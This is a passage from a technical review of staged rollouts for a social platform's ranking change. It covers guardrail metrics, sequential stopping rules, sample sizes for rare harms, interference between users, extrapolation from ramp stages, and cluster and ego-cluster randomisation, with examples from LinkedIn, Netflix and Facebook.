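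More data would not fix the bias from interference, so the comment weight in the earlier example would still pass at both the 5% and 50% stages. *Bias-Aware Guardrail Selection Under Network Interference* (2026) addresses this bias for platforms such as ride-hailing services. Its method bounds the error that arises when the tested allocation differs from the planned one, and subtracts that bound from the guardrail estimate. If no option is then safe enough, the platform keeps its current setup.

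### Stopping rules and repeated checks

A stopping rule is a condition, fixed in advance, that halts or reverses a ramp. The platform should also decide beforehand how to respond when a metric crosses its limit. In *AgentX* (2026), where AI agents run experiments on a commercial recommender system, a severe deterioration blocks the change, a moderate one sends it to a human reviewer, and some metrics are only monitored.

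An ordinary statistical test is designed to be run once, but staff naturally want to check for harm every day. A single test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm when there is no effect. If staff run the test at ten evenly spaced points and stop at the first significant result, that chance rises to about 19%.

Sequential tests keep repeated checks from raising the chance of a false alarm by requiring stronger evidence at each check. *Should I Stop or Should I Go* (Adam, Yin and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with one check halfway through an experiment. An ordinary test for harm at the 5% level would stop the experiment if its test statistic exceeded 1.645. Under the commonly used O'Brien-Fleming correction, the limit is 2.37 at the halfway check and about 1.68 at the end, which keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%.

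This design fixes the number and timing of the checks in advance, but other sequential tests allow a check at any time. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) presents one developed for Netflix, where engineers had been repeatedly running tests designed to be used once, hoping to catch faults early. The new test controls false alarms even if engineers check after every new data point.

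Sequential tests can also end an experiment early because it is going well. In *Let Them Peek*, Perini, Garrard and colleagues (2026) at Meta calculate daily, from day five, how likely a test is to end in a launch, and stop it if the probability is very high or very low. They also adjust for mostly the same people returning each day, which makes each new day's data less informative than if it came from new people. On about 2,000 past experiments, this cut the average length from 14 days to about 8, with error rates consistent with their targets.

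Saving six days on a test of a ranking change also gives creators six fewer days to respond. Spotify (2020) advised running every test for its planned period and stopping early only for harm, which suits this case better.

A stopping rule works only if people follow it. Perini and colleagues report that staff often continue a test after it meets the rule for stopping, either to confirm the result or to let guardrail metrics settle. If the test was due to stop because the change was unlikely to succeed, continuing gives the change extra chances to succeed by luck. Perini and colleagues suggest having an automated agent enforce the rule.

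A platform can also limit the total harm done during a ramp. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) describes a method in which the platform sets a budget for harm across all stages and a maximum chance of exceeding it. If that maximum is 5% and there are four stages, each stage can have about a 1.3% chance of exceeding the budget. Suppose our platform allows 100 extra cases of severe harassment, has used about 10 of them, and considers 4 extra cases per million users the worst plausible rate. The next stage can then include about 22 million people.

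This budget covers the whole ramp, whereas LinkedIn's earlier algorithm assesses each stage separately. But Li, Mao and Bojinov count only harm to people who have the new version, and they assume that nobody's outcome depends on which version others have. At the 50% stage in our example, users with the new ranking see 6 more hostile posts per 100 views than before the ramp, but only 2 of those would count against the budget because the control group also sees more.

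### The arithmetic of rare harm

Suppose that a ranking change raises the rate of some severe harm from 1.0 to 1.2 cases per 100,000 users during a test. The platform wants 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the rise, and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The number of users it needs in each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. With p₁ = 0.000010 and p₂ = 0.000012, n is about 43 million.

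At the 1% stage, 5 million people on our platform get the new ranking. About 60 cases would occur among them, compared with about 50 in a control group of the same size. Chance alone typically produces a difference of about 10, so the test would detect the rise only about 16% of the time.

A larger control group lets the platform test the new ranking on fewer people. If it uses everyone on the old ranking as the control group, it needs only about 25 million people on the new one, which is the size of its 5% stage. The test would still cause about 50 extra cases among them, while a full release would cause about 1,000 in the same length of time.

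Smaller increases are much harder to detect, because the required group size, n, grows with the inverse square of the difference. A rise from 1.0 to 1.1 would require about 165 million people in each group. Even at the 50% stage, with 250 million people in each group, the platform could not reliably detect a rise of less than about 8%.

Gathering evidence that a change is harmless also requires large groups. If a platform requires a non-inferiority test to rule out a rise of 0.2 cases per 100,000, a harmless change would fail about three times in four with 5 million people in each group. An 80% chance of passing would require about 31 million people in each group. Requiring such evidence at a 1% stage is therefore unrealistic, but a platform can require it before raising exposure above 50%.

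### Measures that need fewer people

A platform can look for harm earlier by measuring something more common that tends to accompany it. Perhaps one user in 1,000 blocks someone after receiving hostile replies. Detecting a 20% rise in that rate takes about 430,000 people per group, a hundredth of the number needed for the severe harm. But the two may not rise together. If users stop believing that blocking works, blocking could fall while harassment increases.

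*SAGE* (2026) describes a system that uses a model to judge job search results against a written policy. In one test, a relevance measure based on these judgements changed by 28.9%, while the number of daily users rose by only 0.12%. The team also keeps calculating its measures every day after full release, when there may be no control group left. A platform could use a model to score replies for hostility in the same way, but would need to check the scores against people's own reports.

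Surveys collect such reports directly. In an internal presentation that later appeared in a court case, Instagram (2024) described its June and July 2021 survey of bad experiences. Its existing measure focused on experiences that broke the platform's rules, and the survey was meant to cover bad experiences with other causes too. If 5% of our users reported being a target of hostility in the past week, about 31,000 answers from each group would be enough to detect a rise to 5.5%. The worst affected people may have left the platform or may not answer, so the survey could underestimate the harm.

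Oversampling the people most at risk greatly reduces the number of people a test needs. Suppose 5% of our users are especially vulnerable and account for half of all severe cases, so their rate is 10 per 100,000. If the entire increase falls on them, their rate rises to 14. A test among vulnerable users alone would need about 1.2 million people per group instead of 43 million. But an ordinary 1% stage includes only 250,000 of them, so the platform would have to expose vulnerable people at a higher rate than everyone else. It can avoid this by sending more surveys to vulnerable people who already have the new ranking, which increases measurement without increasing exposure.

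### Looking at the worst-off

Averages can also hide harm that is large enough to measure. If 99% of users see 9.9 hostile posts per 100 views under the new ranking instead of 10, while the other 1% see 19.9, the average is still 10.

Lindon and colleagues faced the same problem when measuring the delay before a Netflix film starts. An extra second matters more to someone with a slow connection, who already waits a long time and may cancel. Their test therefore compares the whole distribution of delays and can detect a difference among the longest delays even when the averages are equal. We could compare our platform's most heavily exposed users in the same way.

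LinkedIn has used a measure of inequality. Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness through Experimentation*, took the Atkinson index, which economists use for incomes, and compared it between treatment and control groups:

A = 1 − [average of x^(1−ε)]^(1/(1−ε)) / average of x

Here x is each user's value on some metric, and ε expresses how much the company dislikes inequality. If everyone has the same value, A is 0. If half the users visit once a week, the other half visit nine times, and ε is 0.5, then A is 0.2, which means the company would give up 20% of all visits to have the rest spread equally.

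Saint-Jacques and colleagues applied the inequality index to thousands of experiments and found that changes with no effect on the average often affected some users. One promotion of a feature had no negative effect on other parts of the site on average but made engagement less equal, and LinkedIn eventually cancelled the promotion. Each month, a team reviewed the experiments with the largest effects on inequality. Using the index doesn't require guessing in advance which group will suffer. However, LinkedIn applied it to measures like visits and job applications, so a user drawn into constant quarrels by a new ranking would seem better off because they visited more often.

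When a platform knows who is vulnerable, it can give that group its own guardrail metric. Reuters' *Instagram shows more ‘eating disorder adjacent’ content to vulnerable teens* (2025) describes internal Meta research on teenagers who said Instagram regularly made them feel bad about their bodies. These teenagers saw significantly more posts that focused on or judged bodies, or that related to disordered eating, than other teenagers did. An average over all teenagers would have hidden this difference, though the finding does not show that the posts caused the feelings.

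Stopping rules also need to account for harm to particular groups. Adam and colleagues simulated an experiment with 2,000 people in which the treatment harmed only 10% of them. A standard sequential test with one halfway check stopped the experiment less than 20% of the time, even when the harm to those people was large. Their alternative uses characteristics such as region or device to estimate how likely the treatment is to harm each participant, then gives more weight in the stopping test to the people most likely to be harmed.

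They tried this on data from a software update with 500,000 users in eight regions. The update made the experience much worse in one region and better in two others. Their method would have stopped the test after 40,000 users, compared with 60,000 for the standard approach. It works only if the platform has recorded data that distinguishes the people at risk. It also performed poorly in simulations with very few participants or hundreds of characteristics, so it may not find the rarest harms.

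### Keeping the groups stable

If users switch between rankings as exposure increases, the groups stop being comparable. Platforms can avoid this with a hash function, which turns a user's ID and the name of the experiment into a number from 0 to 99 that looks random but never changes. At the 1% stage, users with the number 0 get the new ranking. At 5%, users with 0 to 4 get it, and at 50%, users with 0 to 49. Raising the share therefore adds users without moving anyone back to the old ranking. People who join the platform midway get a number in the same way.

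If the platform instead drew new groups at the 50% stage, about half of the people from the first stage would return to the old ranking. They would bring the accounts they had followed and the habits they had formed under the new ranking, so the control group would no longer show the effects of the old ranking alone.

Pooling data across stages can also mislead analysts, because the treatment share changes between stages. Suppose a change has no effect, but everyone sees 10 hostile posts per 100 views on a Friday and 12 on a Saturday. If the treatment share is 5% on Friday and 50% on Saturday, most of the treatment group's data come from Saturday. The pooled averages are 11.8 for the new ranking and 10.7 for the old, so the change appears harmful. Comparing the groups within each day and then combining the differences gives the correct result of zero.

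On the first day of the 50% stage, a few people have had the new ranking for weeks and most have had it for hours. An average over all of them could hide an effect that takes weeks to develop, so analysts should also look separately at the people who joined at each stage.

### What a rollback does not undo

Spotify says its testing software can roll back a change in seconds by setting the share of users who receive it to 0%. This restores the old ranking rule, but the platform it operates on may have changed.

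If our platform rolled back the comment weight at the 50% stage, creators would still be making the provocative posts that had worked for them. People on the old ranking were already seeing 14 hostile posts per 100 views, and the number would return to 10 only if creators changed their habits again. The prediction models would also have been trained on weeks of behaviour under the new weight. Some users would have left, and others would be following accounts they found through arguments. The effect of Luo and colleagues' sleep campaign likewise outlasted the campaign.

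The platform can prepare for some of this by saving a copy of its models before the ramp and labelling the data from the test, so that engineers can restore the old models and keep those data out of later training. It can also keep comparing the two original groups after the rollback. Everyone then has the same ranking system, so a remaining difference would point to lasting changes in the users or in their personalised feeds. Changes in what creators post affect both groups, so the platform can look for them only by comparing later posts with those from before the ramp.

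## Estimating the effect of full release from its stages

By the time a ramp reaches 50% of users, the platform has measured the new ranking's effect at several treatment shares. Analysts often use only the most precise measurement and treat the rest as safety checks. Comparing the stages can show whether users affect one another. With further assumptions, analysts can also use the comparison to estimate the effect of full release while half the users still have the old ranking.

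### A difference that changes between stages

Han, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Interference in A/B Testing with Increasing Allocation*, check whether the difference between the treatment and control groups changes as the treatment share rises. If each user's outcome depends only on that user's own ranking, the difference should vary only by chance, so a larger change suggests interference.

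Competition usually makes the difference shrink as the treatment share grows. In an example from LinkedIn, a new feature improved the member information that advertisers use to choose their audience. When few members had the feature, advertisers could easily find them, so those members saw more adverts than the control group. As more members got the feature, they had to share advertising budgets that had hardly grown, and the difference shrank. Imitation usually has the opposite effect, because people comment more when their friends do. On our platform, the difference for the comment weight grows from 1 hostile post per 100 views at the 5% stage to 2 at the 50% stage.

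Han and colleagues tell such changes from chance with two permutation tests, which we can call the exposure test and the pair test. Both repeatedly shuffle the data in a way that wouldn't systematically change the result if there were no interference. If the real data give a more extreme result than nearly all the shuffled versions, interference is the likely explanation.

The exposure test looks at whether people change when their friends' ranking changes:

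1. Analysts pick a random set of users whose own ranking stayed the same between two stages.
2. For each of them, they calculate the change in the outcome and the change in exposure, such as the share of friends who have the new ranking.
3. They measure how closely the two changes go together.
4. They shuffle the assignments of all the other users, recalculate the exposures and measure the link again, many times over.

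This test requires no assumptions about outside events or about effects that carry over from one stage to the next. Analysts have to guess which kind of exposure matters. A bad guess makes the test less likely to find interference but doesn't produce false alarms.

The exposure test works only if some users are more exposed than others. At a 25% stage, the share of friends with the new ranking typically varies by about 3 percentage points among people with 200 friends. Creators' responses are much harder to detect this way. If each creator has 100,000 viewers, the share of viewers with the new ranking varies by only about 0.1 points among creators. Creators are therefore all under nearly the same pressure to respond, and users differ little in their exposure to those responses.

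For the pair test, analysts match each user who had the new ranking in both stages with one who had the old ranking in both, then calculate the difference within each pair at each stage. Without interference, it shouldn't matter which difference came from which stage, so analysts swap the stages at random within pairs and compare the results with the real data. The test doesn't require a map of friendships. It is also more sensitive, because moving from 10% to 25% raises everyone's exposure by about 15 percentage points.

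The pair test is valid only if effects do not carry over between stages and outside events shift everyone's outcome by the same amount. Both conditions are doubtful for a social feed. For example, an election might produce more provocative posts, which the new comment weight would favour, so the difference would grow even if no user affected another.

Han and colleagues compared the tests in simulations on a Facebook friendship network of 1,657 people at Swarthmore College, and the pair test detected interference more often. However, treated users in the simulations responded three times as strongly to treated friends as untreated users did, and this kind of interference changes the difference between groups.

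### How LinkedIn uses the pair test

LinkedIn's Budget-split system avoids much of the interference in advertising experiments by comparing two separate halves of the advertising marketplace, but it could run only one experiment at a time, and teams waited weeks for their turn. LinkedIn therefore began running the pair test on each new feature after the 25% stage, and it gives the experiments with the strongest evidence of interference priority for Budget-split.

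In the ad-targeting example, comparing the 10% and 25% stages gave strong evidence of interference on both metrics examined. Han and colleagues do not report how many experiments the screen flagged, or how often the Budget-split result then differed from the ordinary test's. Their tests assume that data are complete or at least missing at random, which would not hold if hostile threads drove people off the platform. The platform must also fix the number of stages in advance, so it can't simply rerun the test after every stage and stop at the first sign of interference.

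### When the difference stays the same

A constant difference doesn't rule out interference. *Network Effects in Randomized Experiments* (Trencséni, 2026) simulates networks of up to a billion users who post more when they see their friends post more. In the main version of the model, each additional post a user sees increases that user's own posting by the same amount.

Suppose the new ranking directly makes each user write 1 extra post a week, and at full release the responses among friends raise this to 4. In Trencséni's model, the stages would look like this:

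| Treatment share | Extra posts, new ranking | Extra posts, old ranking | Difference | Average over all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 100% | 4 | – | – | 4 |

The difference is 1 at every stage because both groups have the same share of treated friends and therefore receive the same spillover. The pair test in its default form would not detect this spillover. The exposure test still could, since people with more treated friends would write more.

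An ordinary A/B test underestimates the effect of full release more when people respond more strongly to one another. If each extra post leads the writer's friends to produce half a post in total, the test's estimate is about half of the full-release effect. If they produce 0.9 posts, the estimate is about a tenth. These figures apply to networks where people have similar numbers of friends. When a few users have very many friends, the same behaviour spreads further and the test captures an even smaller share of the full-release effect.

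The effect does appear in the table's last column, the average over all users, which rises in a straight line from 0.4 at 10% to 2 at 50% and 4 at full release. A platform could use this average from a single stage to predict the result of a full release, if the model was right and nothing else had changed the average.

### Extending the curve to full release

Let Y(p) be the average outcome over all users, in both groups, when the treatment share is p. In the notation used earlier for the averages under the new and old rankings,

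Y(p) = p × N(p) + (1 − p) × O(p)

The full-release effect is therefore Y(100%) − Y(0%).

For our comment weight, Y is 10 hostile posts per 100 views before the ramp and 15 at the 50% stage. A straight line through these two points reaches 20 at full release, an increase of 10. The true increase is 12. The usual estimate, the difference in means at the 50% stage, is only 2. The straight-line extrapolation is crude, but it is much closer because it counts the harm that has reached the control group.

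The curve doesn't have to be straight. *Staggered Rollout Designs Enable Causal Inference Under Interference Without Network Knowledge* (Cortez, Eichhorn and Yu, 2022) shows that the curve's shape depends on how many people must have the new version for an effect to occur. An effect that requires one particular person to have it occurs with probability p and adds a term in p to the average. If the effect requires two particular people, such as both sides of a quarrel, the probability is p², and so on for larger groups. If no effect requires more than β people, Y(p) is a polynomial of degree at most β. Measurements at β + 1 different shares, including 0%, then determine the whole curve, and the platform doesn't need to know who influences whom.

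Take a simpler ranking change, where the average number of hostile posts per 100 views is

Y(p) = 10 + p + 2p²

The platform doesn't know this formula, only that the curve has degree 2. It measures an average of 10 before the ramp, 10.12 at 10% and 11 at 50%. Only one curve of degree 2 passes through these three points. A standard method, Lagrange interpolation, gives its value at full release as a weighted sum of the measurements:

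Y(100%) = 9 × Y(0%) − 12.5 × Y(10%) + 4.5 × Y(50%)

This comes to 90 − 126.5 + 49.5 = 13, so the full-release effect is 3 extra hostile posts per 100 views.

The weights depend only on the chosen stages, and an error in a stage's measurement is multiplied by that stage's weight. If the measurement at 10% is wrong by 0.1, the estimate changes by 1.25, which is more than a third of the effect.

### Ramps that stop early

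The errors are much larger if the ramp stops at 10%. With stages at 0%, 5% and 10%, the weight on the 5% stage is −360, so measuring that stage's average 0.1 too high lowers the estimate by 36. The platform would then predict −23 hostile posts per 100 views at full release.

Such an error is plausible. Although chance differences between individuals hardly affect the average with 500 million users, a holiday or a big news story could easily change an average of 10 by 0.1 from one week to the next. By the time the ramp reaches 10%, it has changed the average by only 0.12.

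A straight line is less sensitive to errors but misses the curve:

| Stages used | Type of curve | Estimate at full release (true value 13) | Largest change from an error of 0.1 at one stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0%, 10%, 50% | Degree 2 | 13 | 1.25 |
| 0%, 5%, 10% | Degree 2 | 13 | 36 |
| 0%, 50% | Straight line | 12 | 0.2 |
| 0%, 10% | Straight line | 11.2 | 1 |

Cortez and colleagues analyze this problem more generally and prove an upper limit on the estimate's variance. If the stages are evenly spaced up to a maximum share p, the limit grows in proportion to (β/p)^(2β), where β is the degree of the curve. For a curve of degree 2, stopping at 10% instead of 50% multiplies the limit on variance by 625, and so the limit on the standard error by 25.

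Adding more small stages doesn't help if the curve has to pass through all of them. Cortez and colleagues mention a ramp with stages at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 20%. With a baseline measurement, these stages give enough points to fit a curve of degree 5, but a measurement error of 0.1 at the 2% stage would change the estimate for full release by about 780,000. They recommend choosing a low degree when the right one is unknown.

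A platform that stops a ramp at 10% should therefore not present an extrapolated curve as a forecast of full release. An extrapolation that shows no harm is hardly evidence of safety, because the straight line misses most of the effect and the quadratic curve could give almost any estimate.

### A larger share of a smaller group

A platform can shorten the extrapolation without exposing more people. *Analysis of Two-Stage Rollout Designs with Clustering for Causal Inference* (Cortez-Rodriguez, Eichhorn and Yu, 2025) proposes first selecting part of the population and then running the ramp only there. Suppose our platform is willing to expose 50 million users, or 10%. An ordinary ramp would spread them across the whole platform, and analysts would have to extrapolate from 10% to 100%. If the platform instead selected 100 million people and gradually exposed half of them, analysts would extrapolate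 from 50% to 100%.

The estimate is somewhat biased. If one of two quarrelling friends is outside the selected group, they can never both have the new ranking during the test, so the estimate misses part of the ranking's effect on their quarrel. When all the effects have the same sign, the estimate is too close to zero. Selecting whole communities of connected people reduces this bias because it separates fewer friends. But communities differ from one another, so the estimate depends more on which ones happen to be selected.

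Cortez-Rodriguez and colleagues tested the design on a real network of products that Amazon customers buy together, with simulated responses that depended on groups of up to three products. With 10% of the products treated, an ordinary ramp had a mean squared error (the average squared distance from the true effect) of 38. The error fell to 0.32 when the ramp ran within a random selection of products, to 0.22 when it ran within selected clusters of products with similar features, and to 0.024 when the clusters were based on the actual network.

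The two-stage design brought little or no improvement when responses were simpler and depended on single products or pairs. The best result also came from treating every product in the selected clusters. This leaves no ramp to extrapolate from and makes the design ordinary cluster randomisation, which the next section covers.

### Choosing a curve by leaving out a stage

All these calculations require choosing a shape for the curve. Boyarsky, Namkoong and Pouget-Abadie (2023), in *Modeling Interference Using Experiment Roll-out*, use the ramp to choose between models of interference. They leave out one stage, fit each model to the other stages and measure how well it predicts the missing one. They repeat this for every stage and choose the model with the smallest average error.

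Suppose the platform in the earlier example adds a 25% stage, so that its averages are 10, 10.12, 10.375 and 11. A straight line fitted to the first three predicts about 10.75 at the 50% stage, while a curve of degree 2 correctly predicts 11. This check needs the extra stage because, with only three measurements, leaving one out would leave too few to fit a curve of degree 2.

The comment weight shows why this check matters. Hostile posts per 100 views average 10 before the ramp, 10.05 at 5% and 15 at 50%. A curve of degree 2 fits all three averages exactly but predicts 30 at full release, and the true number is 22. The straight line's prediction of 20 is much closer.

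Boyarsky and colleagues simulated a release to 1,000 users that ramped up to 50% in five equal steps. Their method chose among a model with no interference, one with the right network and one with the wrong network. It chose a wrong model 12.6% of the time, compared with 81.2% when the same amount of data came only from a 50% stage, so changing the share of users between stages provides a lot of information. In three other settings, the method was wrong 15% to 20% of the time. In one of these, ordinary cross-validation, which mixes data from all stages, was wrong 11% of the time, compared with about 20% for their method.

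Boyarsky and colleagues also used the method to choose the degree of a polynomial. It usually selected the right degree, and did so more often with more simulated users. But it can only select the best of the models that analysts supply. They recommend always including a model with no interference. If that model is selected when interference is very likely, the other models probably describe poorly how users affect each other.

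### Using the path between stages

The methods so far use one average per stage and assume that it has settled. Shirani and Bayati (2023), in *Causal Message Passing for Experiments with Unknown and General Network Interference*, use the way the average moves from day to day. In their model, each person's behaviour influences others, who influence others in turn. They prove that in a large population, a simple rule can describe how the overall average changes, even if nobody knows the network. In the version they apply to ramps, it is

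tomorrow's average = a + b × today's average + c × p + d × p × today's average

Here b measures how far today's average carries over into tomorrow, c is the effect of the treatment share, and d allows this effect to depend on the current average.

Suppose the data from our platform's 10% stage fit the rule "5.1 + half of today's average", and those from the 50% stage fit "5.5 + half of today's average". The constant rises by 0.1 for every 10 points of treatment share, so it would be 5 with no release and 6 at full release. The average would settle at 10 with no release and at 12 with full release, so the full-release effect is 2. The platform doesn't have to wait for each stage to settle. Two days into the 10% stage, the average would be only 10.15, but the platform could already calculate from the rule that it would settle at 10.2.

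This works only if the average strength of people's influence on one another stays constant during the experiment and the data cover enough periods to estimate the rule. In one of Shirani and Bayati's simulations, with stages at 20% and 50%, the full-release effect was 10 and the direct effect on a treated user was 1. Their method estimated the full-release effect accurately, while the difference in means measured only the direct effect. On a real Facebook network of 4,039 people, with simulated behaviour, the estimates were slightly biased. The method worked with as few as 500 users, but over about 60 periods, whereas a two-week ramp with one measurement a day has only 14.

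The evidence for the other estimation methods above comes from simulated outcomes, but causal message passing has also had a field test. In *Validating Causal Message Passing Against Network-Aware Methods on Real Experiments*, Tan, Shirani and colleagues (2026) applied it to two experiments by an unnamed company. Both experiments had several stages, and they involved about 7,000 and 4,000 service providers, comparable to drivers on a ride-hailing app. The researchers compared the results with those of a method that uses records of which providers served which customers.

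The two methods agreed on the direction of the effect for all three metrics, and on whether the effect on the main metric was statistically significant. For one metric, economic theory had predicted that ignoring spillover would make the estimate too high, and causal message passing gave a lower estimate.

This is encouraging, but the comparison is between two estimates, so it doesn't show that either method predicted what happened when every provider got the change. For a guardrail metric, agreement on size also matters more than agreement on direction, because a platform needs to know whether hostile posts will rise by 2 or by 12. And several of the researchers helped develop the methods they were comparing.

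### Outside events between stages

Estimating the effect of full release from its stages always requires assumptions about how users affect one another. As *Can We Validate Counterfactual Estimations in the Presence of General Network Interference?* (2025) points out, an experiment reveals what happens under only one of an enormous number of possible treatment assignments. If any user could affect any other in any way, the results would provide no information about the other assignments, including full release.

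The most troublesome assumption is that outside events do not change the outcome between stages. In an ordinary A/B test, an election affects both groups, so its effect largely cancels out. A comparison of the overall average across stages lacks this protection because the stages happen at different times.

An event can even make a harmful change look beneficial. Suppose a bitter news story adds 0.5 hostile posts per 100 views during the 10% stage of the worked example and is over before the 50% stage. The 10% stage has a weight of −12.5, so the estimate for full release falls by 6.25, from 13 to 6.75. Because this is below the starting level of 10, the platform would conclude that the change reduces hostility when it actually increases it.

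Cortez and colleagues suggest correcting for outside events by subtracting changes among people whom the treatment has not affected. On a social platform, such people may not exist, and the correction can then remove the spillover that the extrapolation is meant to capture. In the comment-weight example, the control group's average rises from 10 to 14 because of the new ranking. If the platform attributed this rise to an outside event and subtracted it from the overall average of 15, it would get 11. Extending the straight line to full release would then give 12, an increase of 2, which is the same as the A/B test's estimate.

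A better solution is to give regions different treatment shares at the same time, so that a shared event affects all of them. The next section covers such designs.

### Effects that arrive late

If a stage ends before its effects have settled, the platform extrapolates the wrong curve. In the worked example, suppose only half of the effect that depends on pairs of people appears during each stage. The averages are then 10, 10.11 and 10.75, and the estimate for full release is 12 instead of 13. The platform could not detect the error from the data, because the unfinished effects also form a smooth curve.

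Trencséni's model shows how long settling can take. If influence spreads from friend to friend once a day and each extra post leads friends to write half a post in total, 99% of the full-release effect has appeared after a week. If they write 0.9 posts, only about 52% has. But in most cases the difference between the treatment and control groups settles almost immediately, so a stable difference is no evidence that the stage has lasted long enough.

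Causal message passing can handle gradual effects of this kind only if the pattern is already visible in the early days. If creators wait three weeks before changing what they post, data from a two-week ramp will not include their response.

### Thresholds

Some effects may not begin until most users have the new ranking. For example, creators might ignore the comment weight until it affects 60% of their audience and then change their style within days. No analysis of stages up to 50% could detect this threshold, because the data would look the same without it. Boyarsky and colleagues acknowledge that their method would fail if interference appeared only at 51%. Cortez and colleagues' low-degree curves also generally rule out such thresholds.

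This is a reason to make the stages above 50% much longer than LinkedIn's brief server checks. Our platform could hold the share at 75% for several weeks and write down in advance what it expects. In the worked example, the curve predicts an average of 11.875 at 75%. An error of 0.1 at the 10% stage would change this prediction by about 0.5 and the prediction for full release by 1.25. If the measured average were much higher than predicted, the platform could stop while a quarter of its users still had the old ranking. Testing at 75% would still not reveal a threshold at 80%.

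## Randomising groups, producers, regions and periods

A platform can give the new ranking to everyone in one small part of its network, so that the ranking's side effects can develop there while most users keep the old one. The platform then doesn't have to extrapolate from the early stages of a ramp. That part can be a community of friends, a set of creators with their viewers, or a country. A platform can also switch everyone to the new ranking for a limited period. All these designs depend on how well the chosen part or period is isolated from the rest, and they leave fewer independent units to compare than randomising individual users does.

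### Whole communities

Cluster randomisation assigns whole groups of connected users, instead of single users, to the old or new ranking. *Graph cluster randomization* (2013) developed the method for large social networks, where ordinary random assignment almost never puts all of someone's friends on the same version. If our platform tosses a separate coin for each user to decide who gets the new comment weight, the chance that a given user and their 20 closest friends all get it is about one in 2 million. If those 21 people belong to three clusters and the platform tosses one coin per cluster, the chance is one in eight. Many users then experience something close to a full release, so a quarrel that needs several people on the new ranking can develop.

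*Network experimentation at scale* (Karrer, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes the system Facebook built for such tests. An algorithm forms clusters from records of who interacts with whom. Purity is the share of these connections that stay inside a cluster. A single cluster containing everyone would have a purity of 100%, but there would be no other cluster to compare it with. On a network of about 2 billion nodes and 90 billion connections, Karrer and colleagues found that clusters of very unequal sizes had much higher purity than equally sized ones, with similar precision.

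By default, Facebook runs a cluster-randomised test and an ordinary one side by side. If users did not affect one another, people with the new version would behave the same way in both tests, so a difference between the tests is evidence of interference.

One two-week test hid the row of emojis for replying to Stories (short-lived posts) behind a single button.

| Effect of the new design | Ordinary test | Cluster-randomised test |
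|---|---|---|
| Emoji replies sent by viewers | −23.6% | −23.8% |
| Emoji replies received by creators | +0.7% (not significant) | −6.4% |
| Share of creators who received any reply | −0.05% | −0.91% |
| Creators active each day | −0.17% | −0.25% |

Both tests found the same effect on viewers, but only the clustered test found a clear drop in emoji replies to creators. In the ordinary test, every creator had viewers with both designs, so creators in the two groups received nearly the same number of replies.

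Even the clustered test probably missed most of the effect on creators. Its purity was about 40%, so most interactions crossed cluster borders. Every reply sent is also a reply received, so emoji replies received should fall by roughly 24% at full release, but the clustered test measured about a quarter of that drop.

Clusters also go out of date as people make new connections. Facebook has to halt every test that uses a set of clusters before it can refresh them. Karrer and colleagues picked their examples to illustrate the method, and they expect many product changes do not need it.

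### The loss of precision

People in the same cluster tend to be alike and to experience the same events, so each additional person provides less new information. For clusters of m people each, statisticians measure this loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here ρ is the within-cluster correlation, the share of the variation in an outcome that lies between clusters. Dividing the number of users by the design effect gives the number of independent users who would provide the same information. If a million users are in clusters of 1,000 and ρ is 0.01, the design effect is 10.99, so they provide as much information as about 91,000 independent users. The typical error is 3.3 times as large as in an ordinary test of the same size.

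Adding people to existing clusters hardly improves the estimate. A thousand clusters of 10,000 people contain 10 million users but provide only as much information as about 99,000 independently randomised users. Making the clusters larger can never raise that figure above 100,000. The platform needs more clusters, but dividing the same people into smaller ones separates more friends and lets more of the effect spread between clusters.

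Analysts can recover some precision by adjusting for pre-existing differences between the groups. In Facebook's regional tests, Karrer and colleagues found that this could reduce standard errors by over 30%, about as much as doubling the number of clusters would.

### One member and their contacts

Saint-Jacques, Varshney and colleagues (2019) report in *Using Ego-Clusters to Measure Network Effects at LinkedIn* that when LinkedIn split its network into 10,000 equal clusters, members still had about 80% of their connections outside their own cluster. They therefore built "ego-clusters", each made up of one member (the ego) and people connected to that member (the alters). A coin toss for each ego decides whether the alters get the new or the old version. If all the egos keep the old version, any systematic difference between the two groups of egos must come from their alters. The design assumes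 that only direct contacts matter, so it misses effects that travel through friends of friends.

The method uses a lot of traffic because analysts measure only the egos. LinkedIn has to treat 10 million members to get about 200,000 egos. Each member can belong to only one cluster, so egos lose some of their contacts to other clusters. Suppose each ego loses 20% of its contacts, and half of those have the new ranking. An ego in the treatment group then has 90% of its contacts on the new ranking, and an ego in the control group has 10%. If the spillover is proportional to the number of treated contacts, the test measures 80% of it.

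In one test, LinkedIn made a ranking change similar to our comment weight. The change lowered alters' engagement by 5% but raised actions such as comments, likes and reshares by 16%. The egos' engagement rose by 3.1%, although their own ranking had not changed. An ordinary test would have found the loss among alters but missed the gain among egos. Our platform could use the same design to count the hostile comments that egos receive.

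The evidence from the other two tests is weaker. In one, LinkedIn diverted attention from popular members to those who received little feedback, and egos became 0.3% more likely to post. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 9% of the time. Saint-Jacques and colleagues advise against using clusters that are more than a month old, so the design is poorly suited to detecting harms that build up slowly.

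*Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* describes LinkedIn's later versions, which test how creators respond when their viewers' feeds change. In an earlier version, about 30% of creators' connections, weighted by how much people interacted, were with viewers in the opposite group. Engineers first discarded every creator for whom this figure exceeded 20%. This removed 85% of the creators but lowered the overall figure only to 28.7%, because the discarded creators' viewers still interacted with the remaining creators. The current algorithm removes the worst cases in steps and reassigns their viewers each time, which brings the figure below 10%. Another version also treats creators who share many viewers as a single unit.

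Before randomising, LinkedIn typically removes the 0.1% of creators with the largest audiences, because their effects would spill over between clusters however the clusters were drawn. Analysts then reweight the remaining creators to resemble the whole population. But if nobody like the largest creators took part, reweighting cannot show how those creators would respond.

### Algorithms that learn from each other's data

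When the algorithms in a test share training data, each learns from the other's data, which causes an error that Brennan and colleagues call "symbiosis bias".

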